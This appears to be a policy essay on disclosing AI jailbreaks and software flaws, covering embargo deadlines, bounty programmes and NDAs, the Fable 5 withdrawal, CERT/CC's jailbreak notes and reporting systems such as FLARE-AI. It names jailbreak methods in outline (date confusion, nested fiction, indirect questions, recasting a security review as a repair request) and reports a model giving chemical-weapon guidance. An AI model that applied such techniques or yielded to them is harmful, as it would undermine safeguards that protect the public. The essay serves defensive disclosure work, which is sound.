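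Public records don't yet show faster fixes or faster attacks. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 entries in the CVE catalogue and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had changed noticeably. These two measures don't capture rediscovery, so the findings don't contradict what Anthropic says about it, and a recent change could take time to appear. But the findings do make it doubtful that vendors are already fixing flaws fast enough for a 30-day window.

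Project Zero is moving to a 30-day deadline gradually because vendors told the team that an immediate cut could expose users to unfixed flaws, lead vendors to fix less serious bugs first, or cause some companies to stop trying to meet the deadline. Schoen's older figures support the first worry. Of the eight vendors listed separately, only Linux took under 30 days on average to fix a flaw. Microsoft averaged 83 days, which Schoen attributed partly to its monthly update schedule.

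### When maintainers can't keep up

Large companies can hire more engineers, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and AI has sent them far more reports. Anthropic's dashboard lists 5,087 flaws it had reported to 680 projects by 2 November 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, fixed 629 of the flaws, about 12%. That share is low partly because some of the reports were recent. Some of the flaws may also turn out not to be real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings without having an outside firm check them.

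A deadline can't solve this problem if reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix the flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives six serious reports a month and can fix four. After a year it has 24 unfixed flaws, and a new report will wait six months if the maintainers take them in order. They would miss a 90-day deadline, and they would have started missing a 30-day one earlier in the year. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this situation and concludes that organisations need to increase their capacity to fix flaws, not just to find them.

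AI can help with the fixes, which is part of Anthropic's case for shorter windows. The company includes a suggested patch where it can. But *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the software company 1Password, found that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seldom produced a complete and safe fix for six complicated flaws. The patches often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and some changed how the program behaved. The researchers picked difficult flaws, and stronger models are now available. Still, maintainers have to check any suggested patch they receive, which takes time.

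Maintainers disagree about whether to keep embargoes for flaws found by AI. In an exchange on the oss-security mailing list in April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote of being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI had found, and to give up on embargoes for them. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how much effort the flaw took to find. A flaw that a small model finds on a home computer is quite different from one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Dahlman also pointed out that abandoning embargoes wouldn't reduce the work, because each public report would interrupt whatever the maintainers were already fixing.

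Anthropic's policy makes some allowance for this. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and the company can adjust the deadline for an exceptionally difficult fix. It also tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project a large batch of reports. In November it still held serious reports that were past its old 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This flexibility protects users from some premature disclosures, but vendors that come to expect it have less reason to hurry.

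OpenAI goes further and sets no fixed deadline. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that it usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI left timelines open because it expected AI to find more bugs and more complex ones, some of which would need longer collaboration to fix. Anthropic had much the same expectation but reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines.

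OpenAI's approach is easier on a volunteer working through a long list. It also resembles the arrangement Project Zero abandoned in 2014 because vendors took too long. The exceptions give some protection against a vendor that stalls, but a vendor can't plan around "appropriate diligence" as it can around a date. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI asked maintainers and researchers in October 2026 how long disclosure windows should be, so it doesn't seem to regard the matter as settled.

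Both companies could cite the PHP case in their favor. The response took about two months, so a strict 30-day limit would have exposed a great many websites before their operators were ready. But Wiz's discovery shows that OpenAI and its partners couldn't assume nobody else knew. A short default deadline, with extensions for maintainers who are actively working on a fix, seems better than a rigid limit or no limit. It keeps some pressure on vendors that do nothing, though the researcher has to judge who deserves more time.

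### What a deadline takes for granted

Every version of the rule assumes that the flawed product has an owner who can repair it. Software researchers already make exceptions when a repair is unusually hard. Project Zero waited 216 days to publish Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, and Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. A company can usually fix a jailbreak of its own chatbot, but a general attack method has no owner, and the developer of an open-weight model can't repair released copies.

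A deadline also depends on users installing the fix reasonably soon. Even with ordinary software, they are often slow to do so. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in large organisations. Closed models largely avoid this delay, because their users don't have to install anything.

A flaw stays secret only if others are slow to rediscover it, and rediscovery is hard to define for jailbreaks. Two people who find the same memory overflow in curl have found one flaw, but someone attacking a chatbot can use any text that works, not just the one a researcher reported. For jailbreaks, the formula should therefore use the rate at which anyone finds any attack that gets past the same safeguard, which is likely higher than the rate at which two people find the same input.

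## Which AI developers accept reports of attacks, and on what terms?

An embargo can't begin until a researcher has somebody to report to, but more than a third of AI companies offer no way to report a flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, but only if they have approved the researcher in advance and the researcher has signed a confidentiality agreement. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes or don't mention them.

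### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, took the names from product lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner and looked for each company's policy in the contact files that many websites publish for security researchers, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. For 96 companies (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address. Of the other 168, 48 (18% of all the companies) had policies that mentioned AI flaws.

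They then counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each type of AI flaw. In the table, "model extraction" means copying a model by studying its answers.

| Type of flaw | Accept it | Exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The study first appeared as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. Its figure of 27% for jailbreaks refers to three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, or about 1% of the companies surveyed. A company that doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has no AI provisions in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Ten companies also ran private programmes whose scope the researchers couldn't see.

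Companies that develop models did better than the rest. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws.

Companies seem most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Google said it accepts reports of model extraction because a model's design and weights are sensitive intellectual property. It excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. Meta objected that some AI flaws can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI objected that they "cannot be fixed directly".

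None of these reasons justifies rejecting a report of a serious jailbreak, because such a jailbreak mostly endangers other people and a filter can often block it. Some reports do describe attacks that are hard to reproduce, but a company can address this by requiring a minimum success rate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection through a public Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It offers rewards for attacks that hijack a user's agent, provided they work at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI pays for only in private programmes on particular subjects.

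The main programme concerns biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

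That reward is small next to OpenAI's top payment for a security flaw, which the company raised in November to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Piao and colleagues identified 33 bounties across the industry that published their rewards for AI flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, but none paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary flaw.

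Anthropic's equivalent programme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants need the company's approval and must sign an NDA. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past the filters protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anyone who finds a jailbreak can email it to Anthropic. Under its public policy, updated in May 2026, the company asks for enough detail to repeat the attack, but such reports don't qualify for its ordinary bounty. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish flaws and will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. However, it asks them not to tell the public or any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission.

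Those provisions conflict when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because warning the second company reveals the weakness in the first company's model. The policy also sets no deadline for Anthropic's confirmation, whereas Anthropic publishes the flaws it finds in other people's software after a fixed period unless it grants an extension.

Neither company's weapons bounty covers open-weight models. A researcher who has built an attack on gpt-oss-120b can claim OpenAI's biology reward only if the attack also works on GPT-5.6, and needs to join the programme to have permission to test it on that model.

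### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they could use these to mark a response as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but not to describe a method that works on many requests. They received no acknowledgement after marking a response, and the legal form came with a warning that Google might take no action.

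SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how the company treats every report, but this report described one of the most serious failures a researcher could find.

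Less is known about Chinese developers, even though they make many of the strongest open-weight models. Piao and colleagues list Huawei, which has released open-weight models, among the companies whose policies don't mention AI. A researcher could still send Huawei a jailbreak, but wouldn't know from the policy whether Huawei would treat it as a flaw, pay a reward or set conditions on publication. The Edinburgh sample also included DeepSeek, but the researchers don't discuss its policy individually.

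Some researchers can earn money without joining a developer's own programme. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. A contest can pass findings to several developers at once, as Gray Swan's earlier contest on prompt injection did, but it accepts findings only while it is running and only on the behaviours the organisers chose to test.

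### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two commercial models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* how quickly somebody got past Fable 5's restrictions.

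A separate report, by researchers at Amazon, caused the trouble. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who says the company didn't pay her. She told *The Atlantic* that Fable 5 had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. Willison (2026) quotes her as calling this "the model working as intended".

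The US government disagreed. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter didn't explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

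Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on 1 July.

Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the new filter blocked very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and it chose Moussouris as a reviewer. Still, her account is specific, and the government's letter apparently contained no technical argument to weigh against it.

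An ordinary embargo would probably have covered this case, because the company needed less than three weeks to block the technique. But the government acted before there was a fix. Developers may also have concluded, unhelpfully, that they have more reason to keep researchers from telling anyone else, because a report of a narrow jailbreak can take a product off the market.

### Do researchers have to stay silent?

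Anthropic responded to the episode with a more open programme. Since July, anyone has been able to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the programme does not pay for reports and requires no NDA. Researchers can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers.

| Programme | What it covers | Pay for jailbreaks | Who may take part | Confidentiality and publication |
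|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | $50,000; less for partial success | Approved applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection and other agent risks | None; jailbreaks excluded | Researchers who apply | No terms in the announcement |
| Anthropic, weapons | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Approved applicants | NDA; no publication without consent, even after a fix |
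| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | No NDA; publication after agreeing on timing |
| Anthropic, email | Other jailbreaks | None promised | Anyone not subject to sanctions | Written confirmation before publication |
| Google | Feedback on individual answers | None | Users of its products | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | None | – | No terms for jailbreaks |
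| SpaceXAI | Model problems, by email | None | Anyone | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Huawei | AI flaws not mentioned | Not stated | Not stated | No terms for jailbreaks |

The case for an NDA is strongest when a submission contains a model's dangerous answers, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the developer repairs its filter. The prompts also need protection, at least until there is a fix, because other people could use them. OpenAI presumably also wants to keep its five questions secret so that it can reuse them. An NDA establishes what must stay confidential before the company invites outsiders to seek material that it normally forbids.

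But the existing agreements go much further. Under its weapons programme, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has resolved them. OpenAI's April terms covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants could have to stay silent indefinitely about even the fact that a safeguard had failed, whereas a software embargo normally ends after a few months. They think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

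The restrictions on telling other developers about an attack are harder to defend. It isn't clear whether someone who has submitted a jailbreak to OpenAI may tell Google that it also works on Gemini. Attacks that beat a well-defended model often work on weaker ones, so an agreement that stops a researcher from sharing an attack mostly hurts the developers and users of models with weaker safeguards.

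The biology bounty's terms could also restrict publication of open-weight research. Suppose a university group develops a general method on gpt-oss-120b, finds that it also works on GPT-5.6 and enters it for the bounty. If the word "findings" in the terms covers the method itself, the group would need OpenAI's permission to publish work it had done mostly on an open-weight model. The group should get OpenAI's written answer on this point before it signs.

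NDAs may also discourage some of the people whom developers most want to hear from. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, one commenter on the technology forum Hacker News was interested but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, and that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak. The second claim is a little too strong for Anthropic, which accepts reports by email, but emailing a report for no reward is a weak alternative to a paid programme with staff.

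Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that a company can accept reports on a dangerous subject without an NDA. This may be easier for cyberattacks than for weapons, because details of a software flaw are much less useful to attackers once people have installed the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that outside pressure explains the difference better than the degree of danger does. The programme followed directly from the government's action, which fits their view but doesn't rule out the other explanation.

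They propose a narrower NDA that would permanently keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the safety benefit, but would work less well for a simple attack, which others might reconstruct from even a general description.

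### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

Alongside the cyber programme, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores for four qualities:

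- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in common software, or if no fix is likely soon. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

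Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

Under this rule, a jailbreak of a closed model should score zero if it only unlocks a task that an open-weight model can already perform, because it adds no new capability. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak in that report would probably have scored CJS-0 or close to it.

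Secrecy also affects the rating. A public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a poor guide to whether a researcher should publish, because publication would itself raise the jailbreak's severity rating. The scale doesn't fit open-weight models well either. Nobody can repair released copies, so the exception for jailbreaks without a quick fix could apply to nearly every jailbreak of these models.

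Even with a common scale, the developer still assigns the scores, and there are practical reasons for this. The developer can rerun the attack on the complete product, check whether another safeguard would have caught it, and limit a dangerous answer to a few people. Publishing detailed scoring criteria for biology might also show attackers which answers are most useful.

But a developer has good reasons to give a low rating. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers still dispute its severity ratings and decide on their own when to update safeguards. They add that a company may fear creating a written record that could help someone sue it. That fear might explain SpaceXAI's silence,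 but so might having too few staff to answer reports.

People can more easily agree on whether one prompt gets answers to five fixed questions than on whether a jailbreak is "high" or "critical", although OpenAI still marks the answers and decides what a partial success is worth. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. No such test could have settled that question, and there was no independent body to decide it.

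Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an outside expert. A developer's leaders could overrule the expert, but the developer would have to include each overruling in its published statistics. The appeal is probably the most valuable part, since a developer with excellent criteria can still apply them leniently to itself. An appeal would also mean showing dangerous material to another person, so it makes most sense for the few reports where a rating changes what the developer does.

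### What a programme needs behind it

In September 2025, before most of the current programmes existed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute considered many of these problems in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. The post discusses how far software disclosure practices can help with attacks on AI safeguards, and its principles cover both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the principles draw on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and the institute's experience judging a Gray Swan competition.

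Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main recommendations. A developer should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. It should look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each a unique number and providing tools for copying and sharing it.

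OpenAI's five-question test meets the first recommendation well. Google's feedback buttons fall short of the third because the user gets no acknowledgement and can't describe the method.

The agencies also warned that a bounty alone doesn't make a model safer. Rowe reports that they advised developers to establish mature security management and disclosure procedures first, because developers without them may mishandle reports. The volume of reports can also be a problem. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) describes how Google froze its bounty for open-source software while companies struggled with large numbers of poorly researched, AI-written reports. Jailbreak reports are likely to be at least as hard to sort, because staff have to rerun attacks that work only some of the time and then judge whether the answers are dangerous.

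This gives developers a legitimate reason to vet participants or insist on reproducible evidence. It doesn't justify having no reporting channel, because developers would save the work of sorting reports but miss the good ones too. A small developer could reasonably start with a monitored address, a short statement of what it wants to hear about, and someone who can change a filter, and add rewards later.

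The British agencies left to further research what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, and how to judge severity without knowing where people will use the model. They also asked how developers could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another, cooperation that no company can arrange through its own bounty.

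## Who tells everyone affected when one attack works on many models?

If a jailbreak works on models from eight companies instead of one, the researcher needs eight contacts and a publication date that suits all of them, and has to hope that nobody reveals the attack before then. Software security has had this problem for years and hasn't solved it. Art Manion of CERT/CC told a US Senate committee that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was "largely a solved problem", but disclosure to many vendors was not (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). The committee was investigating Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws that Project Zero kept private for 216 days.

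### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Spectre and Meltdown arise from the way modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. An attacker can use the traces this leaves to read other programs' memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Most fixes needed changes to both the operating system and the processor's built-in code, so chipmakers couldn't protect users alone. Project Zero and several other groups found the flaws at about the same time, and Project Zero eventually agreed with the companies to publish on 9 January 2018.

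| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's own response staff |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other Linux distributors |
| October | Some Linux kernel developers, about part of Meltdown |
| Late December | The FreeBSD security team |
| 3 January 2018 | Everyone else |

The August to October dates come from a kernel maintainer's slides at the 2019 Kernel Recipes conference. According to TechTarget, the chipmakers assumed that Jann Horn of Project Zero had already told Google's response staff, so the staff heard 45 days late. The companies also overlooked web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the group it had built a working browser attack.

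Intel coordinated the response to Meltdown and Spectre and dealt with each Linux distributor separately. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux kernel, complained in a talk reported by eWeek that Intel had forbidden the distributors to talk to each other until the last week of December, so each had developed a different fix. He also said that Intel never told Oracle and excluded Debian, a widely used community version of Linux. FreeBSD, another free operating system, got a confidential briefing, but Tetlow (2018) wrote on its behalf in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* that the late notice had delayed its fixes.

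Smaller cloud companies such as OVH and DigitalOcean learned of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws when the public did. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* describes how they set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do. CERT/CC and its government counterpart, US-CERT, also found out on 3 January. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) was unhappy that a handful of Chinese customers had heard before the US government.

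The embargo ended six days early. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, outside experts had noticed operating-system developers preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw. The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) reported the work on 2 January, and Google published the next day. Intel called this a leak, but it could have happened without any insider talking. Manion noted that information had been appearing publicly since November and doubted that such a big secret could have been kept.

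Intel (2018) argued in a letter to Congress that telling more companies probably would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. The point about leaks is fair, but the claim about speed is hard to reconcile with what happened to FreeBSD and the Linux distributors. Manion was less critical than Kroah-Hartman. He considered the process "reasonably successful" because competitors cooperated and large service providers protected many customers at once, but he thought the companies had been too secretive. He attributed some of the faulty updates that followed to a lack of preparation time. One update, for Windows 7, accidentally let any user take control of the computer. Intel learned from the complaints and gave Linux developers proper notice of a related flaw that became public in August 2018.

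### What one more recipient costs

Suppose that each party that knows about a flaw has the same chance *p* of leaking it before the agreed date, independently of the others. With *n* parties, the chance of at least one leak is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each party independently has a 2% chance of leaking the attack, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five parties and 55% with 40. That is a reason to tell fewer parties, but a party that isn't told can't protect its users on the day of publication.

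A simple calculation weighs the risk of a leak against the benefit of telling another party. Suppose the parties who already know serve 80% of users, and a leak would expose all of those users before their fixes were ready. Telling another party multiplies the chance of keeping the secret by 0.98. To make up for that, the new party must serve at least 0.8 × (0.02 / 0.98), or about 1.6% of users. The number of parties who already know doesn't affect the answer. On these assumptions, a researcher should tell a host that serves 10% of users but not a firm that serves 0.1%, even though many such firms together might serve a lot of people.

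The risk of a leak also grows with the length of the embargo. If each party has a 2% chance of leaking *per month*, 40 parties keeping a secret for one month are as risky as five parties keeping it for eight. Cases with more participants therefore need shorter embargoes, as Manion concluded from experience. The Linux kernel's security team normally allows only seven days for ordinary software flaws.

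The 2% is invented, and the true figure for experienced recipients is probably much lower. CERT/CC tells more parties than Intel did, and Manion knew of only a few resulting leaks in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. At 0.1% per party, telling 40 would carry a risk of about 4%. But the formula leaves out how the Spectre and Meltdown embargo failed, when outsiders saw the repairs under way. That should be less of a problem for closed AI models, because a company updates a filter on its own servers, and an attacker who notices that a jailbreak has stopped working must already have had it.

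### CERT/CC's two jailbreak notes

CERT/CC has coordinated jailbreak reports much as it does software flaws, with mixed results. In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak that exploited ChatGPT's confusion about dates. According to SC Media, he tried to contact OpenAI without success and then went to CERT/CC. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), numbered VU#733789, on 30 January, after its usual limit of 45 days. Its staff had reproduced the attack several times, and ChatGPT answered their prompt even after removing it for violating its usage policies.

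CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the reporter. But OpenAI's entry further down the same page has the status "Unknown" and no statement. CERT/CC didn't describe what OpenAI had changed or mention testing the attack again, so readers can't tell whether the mitigation worked.

The second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), covers one jailbreak from Kuszmar and another from Jacob Liddle. Kuszmar's used nested fiction and worked on eight companies' services, while Liddle's used indirect questions and worked on seven of the eight. The prompts for each were almost identical from one service to the next. CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025.

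| Company | Notified | Notice before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 days | None |
| Microsoft | Not listed | – | – |

The companies got very different amounts of time. Microsoft isn't on the list, although CERT/CC named Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. Someone may have told Microsoft another way. Evidently, even a coordinator with decades of practice can have gaps when one report concerns eight companies.

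DeepSeek, the only company with a published reply, argued that no information had leaked because the model had made up the "internal parameters" in the example. It considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The vendor list therefore marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, although the description above it includes DeepSeek among the affected services. The old disagreement over whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability thus leaves DeepSeek's customers unsure whether they have a problem.

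CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. It may have received some of the statements privately, but the note doesn't identify which services changed. curl's advisory, by contrast, listed every affected version and the version that fixed the flaw. Still, two people got their findings to seven companies through one organisation, and at least one of them had previously failed to reach even one company by himself.

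### One form for many recipients

Without a coordinator, someone reporting a flaw to several developers has to fill in several forms. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues described FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system they built largely to remove that chore. They began by comparing 12 existing systems run by AI developers, security bodies and AI incident databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some provision for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

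Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and four people from coordination bodies. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. People who send reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. As a compromise, FLARE-AI has six required fields and 17 to 30 fields in total, depending on the reporter's earlier answers.

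The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the reporter gets instructions for contacting the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter identifies the model and describes the flaw. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients, starting with the model's developer. The reporter chooses who gets the file, or downloads it without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

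A researcher could report the attack through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage its cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's staff and a specialist AI team review each report submitted there and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually isn't checking whether other companies' products share it. CERT/CC can do that checking, which probably helps most researchers more than the time saved on forms.

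FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. When it launched on 1 July, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). For the rest, it gave the reporter a list of recipients and a file to send. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Even when the reports all arrive, someone still has to coordinate the recipients. Unless CERT/CC or somebody else takes on the case, they have no common publication date and no one to ask for an extension. A tool that makes it easy to tell 40 organisations also makes a leak more likely. The suggested recipients can include incident databases, several of which publish reports, so a researcher who wants an embargo should leave those out at first.

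### Who would run the embargo?

FLARE-AI grew out of a more ambitious 2025 proposal by Longpre and 33 co-authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, describes it as a central body that would receive reports and pass them along the whole supply chain. Recipients would include data providers, model developers, hosts, app makers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. The centre would set the delay for sensitive flaws and help companies negotiate an extension if they needed more time.

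Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house with broader duties. It would check the identity of anyone who submits a jailbreak, grade every submission against one standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. It would also help developers share training data for their filters. After the embargo, it would pay the researcher from a fund supported by the developers and publish statistics on how quickly developers fixed each model's flaws. This would address the main weakness of single-developer programmes, under which a researcher has to choose between one company's bounty and warning the others.

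The developers' money is a possible problem, since a company that dislikes its statistics could threaten to stop paying. Notifying governments might cause more trouble. Manion observed that vendors hesitate to warn governments early because governments are both their customers and their regulators, and it isn't obvious which governments should be told. Since Fable 5 was withdrawn, an American developer has a concrete reason to want a fix ready before officials learn of a jailbreak. If China's disclosure rules apply to jailbreaks, they may also limit what a researcher there can send to a foreign clearing house.

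Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case involving many vendors. The alternatives he suggested were a more formal network of coordinators, a group of national response teams, or an independent organisation. CERT/CC already works informally with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. A network might suit AI better than a single body, because a Chinese developer might deal more readily with a coordinator that has no connection to the US government. CERT/CC's notes carry the line "Sponsored by CISA", the US cybersecurity agency.

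The developers have meanwhile created their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks.

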